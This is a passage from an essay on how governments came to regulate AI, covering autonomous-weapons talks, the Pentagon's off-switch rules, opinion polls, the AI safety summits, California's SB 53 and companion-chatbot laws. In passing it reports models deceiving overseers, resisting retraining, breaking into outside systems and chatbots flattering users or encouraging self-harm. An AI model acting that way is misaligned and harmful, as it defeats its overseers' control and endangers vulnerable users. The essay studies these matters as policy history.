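They also measured how risky people thought AI was in general, with items on job losses, the manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives, and threats to humanity's existence. Contrary to their expectations, people who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept military AI, including the fully autonomous weapon. Perhaps people who think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous want their own side to have it, or perhaps they simply expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation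 is right. The belief that machines should never make decisions about life and death did predict opposition to the autonomous weapon.

### Eleven principles in Geneva

The Geneva talks began with informal meetings of experts in 2014. In 2017 a formal group of government experts, open to every country in the convention, took over. By August 2018 its members had agreed on ten guiding principles, and in 2019 they added another, on the interaction between people and machines. That November the member states endorsed all eleven, which are not binding.

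The group affirmed that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It said that weapons should operate within a chain of human command, and that states should review new weapons for legality, assess risks throughout development, and consider the danger of hackers taking over a weapon or terrorists acquiring one. States should also consider how the technology might help armies obey the law, and avoid hampering its peaceful uses. The list covers human control and dangerous capabilities, but it does not mention bias or require explanation or disclosure.

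One of the principles states agreed on was that emerging technologies in this area "should not be anthropomorphized" when states craft policy. No other intergovernmental text of the period contains a similar rule, and readers may well take it as a rebuke to the campaign against "killer robots", with its talking robot and memorable name.

The legal argument for the principle is that the laws of war oblige commanders and soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. If diplomats talk about a weapon that "decides" whom to attack, they may end up asking whether the weapon obeys the law, when the duty belongs to the people who launched it. The United States had made this argument before the principle existed. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war states that these obligations apply to persons and not to weapons, and American diplomats repeated this in a paper for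 the group in 2017.

Opponents of the weapons had their own reason to want the same rule. In 2012 Sharkey criticised the habit of calling robots "ethical" or "humane", which he thought implied abilities they did not have. He had in mind researchers such as Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who argued that armed robots might one day behave better than frightened soldiers. The principle therefore suited both a government that wanted to keep its options open and a campaigner who wanted the weapons banned. The group's reports do not attribute principles to particular delegations, so we can't tell who proposed it. It was most likely the Americans, given their earlier paper.

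The governments agreed that a weapon is not a person and concluded that people must stay responsible for it, as the British group had done in 2010 when it rewrote Asimov's laws. Their refusal to anthropomorphise the weapons was therefore not a way of dismissing the issue.

### From principles to a mandate

In 2019 Human Rights Watch described further guiding principles as diplomatic "treading water". The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia did so in 2018, preventing negotiations and shortening the following year's talks. In December 2021 a review conference again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

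Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions can pass by majority vote. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against. A year later the vote was 166 to three. Meanwhile, in Geneva, the member states instructed the experts to formulate elements of an "instrument" in time for the next review conference in November 2026, but did not settle whether it would be a treaty.

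When that conference opened, Euronews' *Countries to decide future of ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026) and other coverage used the old name. Halfway through, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 21 November the governments agreed to start developing international rules, giving the experts two years to draw up a text and leaving open whether it would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026), which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous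 weapons* (2026) attributed to American and Russian opposition.

After thirteen years, governments had agreed to write rules about human control of weapons, which is more than we would expect from the steering claim. Public opinion probably played a modest part. The campaign's name gave journalists a reason to cover a technical negotiation, and friendly governments could cite its polls, but the countries with the most to lose from a ban resisted it despite public opinion at home and abroad. No study separates the effect of the name from that of the war in Ukraine, where armed drones made a predicted problem current news.

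### The Pentagon's rules of 2012

The American military had written rules on autonomy before the campaign existed. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch had published its report *Losing Humanity* only two days earlier, too late to have prompted the directive.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it leaves them to work out what is appropriate. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The campaigners wanted more, and Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", which implies that a person understands a particular attack and can intervene in it. A commander might satisfy the Pentagon's wording by using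 good judgment when launching a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

Most of the directive is about malfunction. It aims partly to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", attacks on people or things the operators did not intend to hit. The listed causes include software errors, jamming, enemy hacking and miscommunication between people and machines. A weapon should complete its attack within the time its commander intended, and otherwise stop or request human input before continuing. Its controls should be easy to understand, give traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

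The Pentagon had seen failures of this kind, which gave it reason to write a rule regardless of any fears inspired by films. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries, which can identify and fire at incoming missiles with very little human involvement, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Reviewers found that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

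In January 2023 the department revised the directive. It kept the wording on human judgment and the procedures for deactivation, set up a working group to advise on reviews, and required any AI in such weapons to follow the ethical principles it had adopted in the meantime.

### Where "governable" came from

Those principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The board began work in July 2018, weeks after Google gave up Project Maven under pressure from its staff. Over fifteen months it held public sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, took written comments from the public and consulted more than a hundred experts. It recommended five principles in October 2019, and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, adopted them with changes in February 2020.

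The consultation was open to the public, but the timing and the choice of universities suggest the board was thinking mainly about engineers. The Pentagon needed them, and some had just refused to work for it. The general public was less of a worry, since in the 2018 poll by Zhang and Dafoe more Americans trusted the military to develop AI than trusted Google.

| Principle | What the department promised in 2020 | Forerunner in the 2012 directive |
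|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff will use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for AI | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | None |
| Traceable | Relevant staff will understand the technology, with methods and data they can audit | Traceable feedback to the operator |
| Reliable | AI will have well-defined uses, with testing throughout its life | Realistic testing before use |
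| Governable | Designers will build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour | Procedures to switch functions off; attacks that stop if they overrun |

Only the principle on bias has no forerunner in the directive, and it is the one that resembles civilian AI ethics. The board avoided the word "fair" because the armed forces try to keep an unfair advantage over their enemies. The board had wanted the department to avoid bias that would inadvertently harm people, in combat or elsewhere. Esper's version weakened this commitment by dropping the reference to harm and promising to "minimize" bias instead of avoiding it.

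"Governable" is the principle most closely related to loss of control. Disengaging a system means making it break off what it is doing, as when a drone abandons an attack, and deactivating it means shutting it down. The duty falls on designers, because a commander can only shut down a weapon that was built to allow it. The board's own wording called for "human or automated" disengagement of systems that showed unintended "escalatory or other" behaviour. Automated disengagement matters because if an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, no human order will reach it, and the drone itself must recognise that something is wrong and stop. Esper's version left out both phrases, so it no longer specifies who or what stops the system.

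Public fear is the least convincing of the principle's possible sources. People in the Ipsos surveys objected above all to machines deciding to kill, which the principle does not address. A weapon that chose its own victims as its designers intended and had a working off switch would be fully governable. The principle does address the worry about technical failure, but fewer than half of the opponents in those surveys shared that worry, and the Pentagon was already writing rules about such failures before the campaign began.

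Engineering practice explains more. With any dangerous machine, from a lift to a reactor, engineers plan to detect unintended behaviour, limit the damage and shut the machine down, and the 2012 directive had already applied this idea to weapons. The rest comes from military command, where an officer answers for what the unit does. A weapon that nobody can recall breaks the chain of command that makes this possible. The board's word "escalatory" suggests a related fear, that a machine might start or widen a fight that no commander had ordered.

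Rules of this kind are older than the word "robot". In 1907, thirteen years before Čapek's play, a Hague convention forbade navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour of the navy losing control of them. Diplomats wanted to protect neutral shipping from weapons that went on killing after everyone had lost track of them.

None of this was designed for a system that resists being switched off, a problem that civilian texts on loss of control took up a few years later. The Pentagon assumed that its machines might break, drift or be hacked, and that a working off switch would then be enough. By 2026 the arguments had moved on to whose rules should apply, as the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic publicly disputed the restrictions Anthropic wanted to place on military uses of its models.

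### NATO's version

In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The last five match the Pentagon's principles, while the Americans had treated lawfulness as a foundation rather than a principle. Under governability, allies must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Under bias mitigation, allies promise only to minimise bias, as the Pentagon had.

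NATO added one requirement to governability, "appropriate human-machine interaction", which echoes the principle the Geneva experts added in 2019. Otherwise, its thirty member governments accepted almost the same wording, although public opinion differed widely among their countries. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, 78% of Turks and 72% of Germans opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans.

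## Loss of control enters official texts, 2023–2026

In 2023 civilian governments took up a problem that the Pentagon's off-switch rules had not covered, that of a system that works well but still escapes the control of the people running it. On 29 March the British government published a white paper with five principles for regulating AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to contest a decision. It mentioned existential risk only in passing. Seven months later the same government persuaded 27 other countries and the European Union to sign a declaration that named problems of control as a danger.

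### Seven months in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, which had run the Asilomar conference, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

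Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met those three company heads six days before the statement. The day after it, he said such reports would worry people and he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking at the matter carefully. A week later he announced a summit. He appointed Ian Hogarth to run a new government taskforce on AI. Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay that April about the race to build "God-like AI".

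Sunak was acting on what he presumed the public thought, as the research councils' officials had in 2010. But those officials wanted to draw attention away from frightening stories, while Sunak tried to calm people by addressing a frightening risk. In October he told an audience that in extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely, then added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over". He evidently worried about sounding alarmist, but he kept the subject on his agenda.

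### What people told the pollsters

The best long series on general attitudes to AI comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) prints the results of all six waves:

| Fieldwork | US adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
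|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022, when ChatGPT was two weeks old, and the following summer, so it rose before the Bletchley summit. It has barely moved since. (The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, so that first figure is not strictly comparable.)

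The question is about daily life, and someone can answer "more concerned" without having thought about runaway machines. In 2021 Pew asked the concerned group to explain why in their own words. About 19% mentioned jobs, 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful or outsmarting people, and hardly anyone mentioned bias. People still worry about jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

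Other pollsters asked directly about threats to humanity in the first half of 2023. They included Monmouth University, YouGov, the research group Rethink Priorities, and Ipsos working for Reuters:

| Poll | US adults surveyed | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | 805 | How worried are you that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 55% very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in 2015 |
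| YouGov, April | 20,810 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 | Which of these threats is most likely to cause human extinction? | 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | 4,415 | Does AI put the future of humanity at risk? | 61% yes, 22% no |

The differences come largely from how the questions are asked. About half of people or more say they are bothered when asked about a single danger, but almost nobody picks AI when choosing one danger from several. Rethink Priorities also found that about seven in ten Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

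Monmouth's poll is the most useful of the four for dating the change because it repeated an old question and came before both letters. Worry about human survival had therefore grown before famous scientists called for a pause. The later polls are harder to interpret. YouGov asked about the end of the human race while the pause letter was in the news, and also asked about the pause, so the experts had partly influenced the pollsters' questions.

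### Bletchley and Seoul

The next table sets the wording on control in each of the main texts beside the latest Pew survey completed before the text's release. Pew published its August 2024 results after the Paris statement and its June 2025 results after the European code, so neither text could have drawn on the results listed beside it. Pew's figures describe Americans, so they are only a rough guide to opinion behind the international and European texts.

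| Text | What it contains on control | Latest Pew survey, by fieldwork date: more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | 52% |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Nothing specific; each company sets its own thresholds for severe risks | 52% |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Nothing | 51% |
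| EU code of practice, July 2025 | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | 50% |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | 50% |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | No pillar on control; one on secure and trusted AI | 50% |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Models should not hack or enter technical systems in ways nobody intended | 52% |

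*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned that deliberate misuse and failures of alignment, in which a system does not do what people want, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" because nobody fully understood what the most capable models could do. An earlier paragraph also lists transparency, fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias among the issues that governments need to address, and describes them all as critically important.

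As host of the AI Safety Summit, Britain had chosen the subject beforehand, and could have chosen another, such as hiring software. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the aim as finding the next steps for safe "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

The Biden administration was already moving in the same direction, with more specific wording. In May 2023 President Joe Biden met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). That July, seven companies promised to test their models for bias, discrimination and several dangers, including the models' ability to copy themselves. Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, Biden signed an executive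 order (reprinted by GovInfo) calling for tests to ensure that AI systems "function as intended". The order also required companies to report on models that could help people build weapons or that could escape human oversight by deceiving people.

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December, a month after Bletchley. They added a recital on general-purpose models, for which the Commission's 2021 proposal had contained no rules. The recital repeats the Bletchley declaration's phrase about control almost word for word and also mentions self-copying models and harmful bias. Mentions of loss of control therefore spread through official documents partly by copying, as mentions of fairness had spread through the earlier ones.

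At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, as Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. Each company would decide for itself which risks were severe and how much risk was too much. Ministers were more specific the next day, when 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. According to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, those thresholds could also cover a model's ability to evade human oversight.

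The companies had promised to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, and several wrote loss of control into them. Google's stricter framework, with its rules on models that deceive their overseers, came out six days before that summit began. So the Seoul commitments did more about control than their wording suggests. (The OECD added its override clause in the same month as the Seoul summit.)

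But the leaders who met in Seoul had also begun to widen the agenda. Safety had been the purpose of the previous meeting, while *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals.

### Paris turns to opportunity

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It covered access for poorer countries, open and ethical systems, jobs, energy use and competition. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but did not mention loss of control.

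The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, about two weeks before the Paris AI Action Summit, included a section on loss of control. Governments had commissioned the report at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and an international panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it. It defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts agreed that existing systems could not do this, but disagreed widely about how likely it was in the following years.

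Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris statement. The British government said the text did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American objection was nearly the opposite. Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and Kratsios (2026) later described the speech in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

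The signatories of the Paris statement kept openness and ethics and dropped loss of control. This appears to fit the steering claim, but opinion polls had hardly moved since Bletchley. If public fear of runaway machines had made officials avoid the subject, it should have done so in 2023, when the fear was new and the newspapers were full of it. Officials could prefer a summit about investment without thinking loss of control was science fiction, and President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce more than €100 billion in investment.

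Public support for AI regulation grew in Britain, where 72% of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute in late 2024 that they would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. In the United States, concern among young adults rose after the summits had begun. Pew found that 39% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024, 47% in June 2025 and 55% in June 2026. Pew reports that their worries are mostly about jobs, creativity and human connection, none of which would have pushed officials back towards focusing on loss of control.

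### When governments cut fairness instead

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The institute kept studying dangerous capabilities and whether models could escape oversight. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to AI risks. The plan also called for investment in AI control, although its main message was that America had to win a race. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes the plan's opening claim of a race for "global dominance".

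Both decisions reversed the trade-off described in the steering claim. They had obvious political causes, particularly in Washington, where "bias" had become a partisan word. But they show that officials who want to narrow the meaning of AI safety don't necessarily begin by dropping the risk that sounds like a film plot.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to manage the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how they can comply. Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from about a thousand participants. Their published draft of November 2024 listed six systemic risks, including loss of control and large-scale discrimination. The final version of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The drafters had moved discrimination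 to a list of risks for companies to consider, and members of the European Parliament and rights groups objected.

In 2019 the Commission's expert group reduced its long-term concerns to a paragraph and a footnote. In 2025 a different group of experts working for the Commission made it compulsory to consider the most important of those concerns, and demoted discrimination. Discrimination is still a central subject of the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses.

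Marietje Schaake, who in 2016 tried to delete Frankenstein's monster and the warning about superintelligence from the European Parliament's robotics resolution, chaired the working group on how companies should govern these risks. Her group did not write the list of risks, but her part in regulating them suggests that her earlier objection was to a forecast that looked premature.

European public opinion does not explain the change well. In a Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 people in spring 2024, 84% agreed that AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. In 2017, 88% had said that robots and AI required careful management, so on the closest measure available, Europeans had not become more anxious. When Pew asked people in 25 countries about AI in spring 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was 50% in Italy and the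 United States, and 16% in South Korea.

### California writes escape into law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the group, had urged her Google colleagues in 2017 to keep AI out of the publicity about Project Maven. The group's report, published in June 2025, noted that evidence of loss-of-control risks had grown in the three months since its draft. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026.

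Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

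The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Reportable incidents include a model using deception to evade its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows an increased risk of catastrophe. The clause reflects earlier tests in which researchers had caught models deceiving them.

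Americans favoured such rules but did not single out loss of control. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults that spring, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question combined two subjects that the public probably thinks of differently, and people who cared only about their medical records would have said yes.

### New Delhi, then Washington

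India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 went further in the direction of the Paris summit. Bhavsar (2026), in *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI*, reports that 88 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, adopted a declaration with seven pillars, among them economic growth, science, social empowerment and wider access to AI resources. The adopted text begins with the wish to share AI's benefits among all humanity. The revised draft from nine days earlier, recorded in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), begins the same way, so the theme was not a last-minute compromise.

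The declaration's passage on security emphasizes voluntary measures led by industry. MeriTalk, an American news site about government technology, contrasted this with Bletchley's emphasis on safety and noted that it matched the Trump administration's position. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described the administration's message as a rejection of global governance. This helps explain why the United States could sign in New Delhi after refusing to sign in Paris.

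Seven months later, in June, President Donald Trump signed an order under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to new AI models for 30 days before release, so that officials could look for cybersecurity threats (Atlantic Council, *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, 2026). His administration had changed course on AI in the spring. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributed the change to models that could find security flaws with extraordinary speed. Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, from the public.

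OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and over the summer Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also reached outside systems during tests. In early August the administration met the leading companies and announced another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reported the meeting and the framework in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and the same newsletter covered OpenAI's account of how its agents had coordinated during the Hugging Face attack.

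On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Each company commits to four layers of checks, none of which concerns discrimination. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor will assess them independently, and a committee of the board will oversee both.

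Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, linked the clause on hacking to the companies' disclosures, and the clause's wording closely matches the incidents they disclosed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also presented the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, but noted that it left the industry to police itself.

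The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observed that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors' work has no deadline. A company could therefore meet its 2026 auditing commitment by hiring an auditor, even if no audit has begun.

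The administration had not become cautious about AI in general. Four weeks before the accord, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina had issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and the revival of factories.

In the months before the accord, most Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, and 68% chose "too little" over "too much" or "about the right amount", including 58% of Republicans. In February and March, 65% of 1,330 adults had given the same answer, a difference within the margin of error. Demand for regulation was therefore already high before most of the summer's incidents became public.

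But the accord does not cover much of what worried these respondents. When asked about the next ten years, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in four months, the sharpest change in the survey. Annenberg's list of 13 areas did not include loss of control, so we can't say how worried people were about it.

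### Which causes fit which texts

ChatGPT's release is the best explanation for the rise in public concern, because Pew's measure jumped in the eight months that followed and stayed up. It explains the official texts much less well. Concern stayed between 50% and 52% in every Pew survey from 2023 to 2026, while official attention to loss of control appeared at Bletchley, disappeared in Paris and New Delhi, and came back in Washington. Public concern was too steady to account for those changes. At most, it made it easier for governments to raise the subject if they already wanted to.

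The host's priorities explain most of the variation among the summits. Britain wanted to focus on frontier risks, France on investment, and India on access and development. Once Britain was no longer drafting the main statement, loss of control dropped out of it, although the British government still wanted stronger language on security.

The expert letters fit Britain's change of mind best. The white paper came out a week after the first letter, too soon for the letter to have affected it, and Sunak announced the summit eight days after the second. He met the company heads between the two letters, so we can't separate the effect of public letters from that of private conversation. Sunak may also have mainly wanted Britain to lead on something after leaving the EU, but even then the letters determined which issue it could lead on. The experts had changed their minds partly because of advances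 in the models, so the letters were also a way for those advances to influence politicians.

AI capabilities had a more direct influence later. California's advisers cited new evidence from models, and the White House reversed its policy after a model proved too good at finding security flaws. The European code, however, listed loss of control in its first draft, before the best-known experiments on models that deceive their overseers or resist retraining appeared in December 2024. Those experiments can't have prompted the listing, and the drafters were more likely following the AI Act's recital, and through it Bletchley.

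Incidents explain only the newest official text on loss of control. The Bletchley text covered the risk before any model had broken into a real company's systems. By September 2026 several had, and the resulting clause was the narrowest and most practical of all the wording on control. The break-ins also changed the commercial argument against mentioning loss of control, because saying nothing had become more alarming than mentioning it. At the signing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The OECD's drafters had also wanted to build trust, but through fairness and transparency.

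### A rebellious mind or a disobedient program

Most of the wording in these texts concerns systems that fail to do what people intended. None of the texts describes a robot or mentions machines that feel, suffer or want rights, but several drafters used verbs normally applied to people. In the European code, for example, loss of control may come from deception, power-seeking or a model's resistance to having its goals changed. In the terms used by Freire and colleagues, this wording attributes agency to machines but not experience. The California legislators came closest to a human comparison when they listed crimes, but they were concerned with a model's conduct rather than its nature.

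The warning about loss of control may have survived partly because it was separated from the question of whether machines might have minds. A minister at Bletchley could sign a sentence about "issues of control" without taking a view on that question. By contrast, the Commission's expert group had cut down its warning along with its remarks on conscious machines. Campaigners had also helped separate the two. The 2023 pause letter included a question about developing "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, but the one-sentence statement two months later did not describe the AI.

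The Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed 3,500 adults between 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on AI that can feel. About one in five believed that some existing systems could already feel. Governments, by contrast, have written a good deal about the possibility that AI will escape human control, but not about AI that can feel.

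The polls' wording reveals little about what people feared. Monmouth asked about "machines" and YouGov about "AI", so a respondent could have pictured a metal soldier, a chatbot or a failure of the electricity grid.

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that earlier American officials had avoided. The new term covers every kind of AI, including mail-sorting software, and Trump uses it as praise. Officials evidently no longer find it too ridiculous to print, but anyone in the federal government who wants to warn about machines more intelligent than people will now need a different term.

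## Laws on humanlike chatbots, 2025–2026

While some officials were writing clauses about models that escape control, others began to regulate chatbots for being too humanlike. They focused on companion chatbots, conversational AI services built for ongoing emotional interaction. Users choose or invent a character, talk to it for weeks or months, and may come to treat it as a friend or partner. The European Parliament had warned about emotional bonds with robots in a nonbinding 2017 resolution. Binding rules took effect in New York, California and China between November 2025 and July 2026.

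### The deaths behind the laws

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued Character.AI that October. The company's lawyers argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground and let the family argue that the app was a defective product. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that AI companies can't count on free speech as a defence against product liability. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this and similar cases.

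Other families had similar stories. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that a Colorado girl named Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork and which had not been marketed to him as a companion.

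In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, describe a Chinese case from June 2025 in which chatbots on the app Zhumengdao encouraged a ten-year-old girl to harm herself. They also discuss a lawsuit that alleges ChatGPT fed the paranoid delusions of a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself.

Even in that last case, the man himself committed the violence. The complaint against the chatbots is that they were always available, agreed with whatever the user said, and didn't send for help. Some experimental evidence supports the concern about agreement. Dong and Wang cite a 2026 study in *Science*, which found that flattering answers from AI made people less willing to repair their relationships with others and more dependent on the AI.

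### New York and California

New York's legislators passed the first American law on companion chatbots as part of the state's 2025 budget, and it took effect on 5 November. It covers systems that remember a user's earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, but not customer service or productivity tools. Operators must tell every user that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go into a suicide prevention fund.

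In California, Senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, three months after Setzer's mother sued. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026), a Fudan University researcher's comparison of Chinese and American rules, traces the bill's amendments. Padilla's first version would have barred chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people at slot machines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had also opposed the broad version of California's 2018 bot law, objected that there was too little evidence of chatbot addiction to justify government intervention. Legislators deleted the clause, along with a requirement for independent audits that the state's chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups had opposed as costly and of doubtful benefit.

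The law that took effect on 1 January 2026 mostly covers disclosure and crises. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They must always tell users they know are minors, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. They must keep a companion chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to take part in sexual conduct. They must also publish their procedure for handling suicidal users and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's suicide prevention office how often they referred someone to a crisis service. People who suffer actual harm can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

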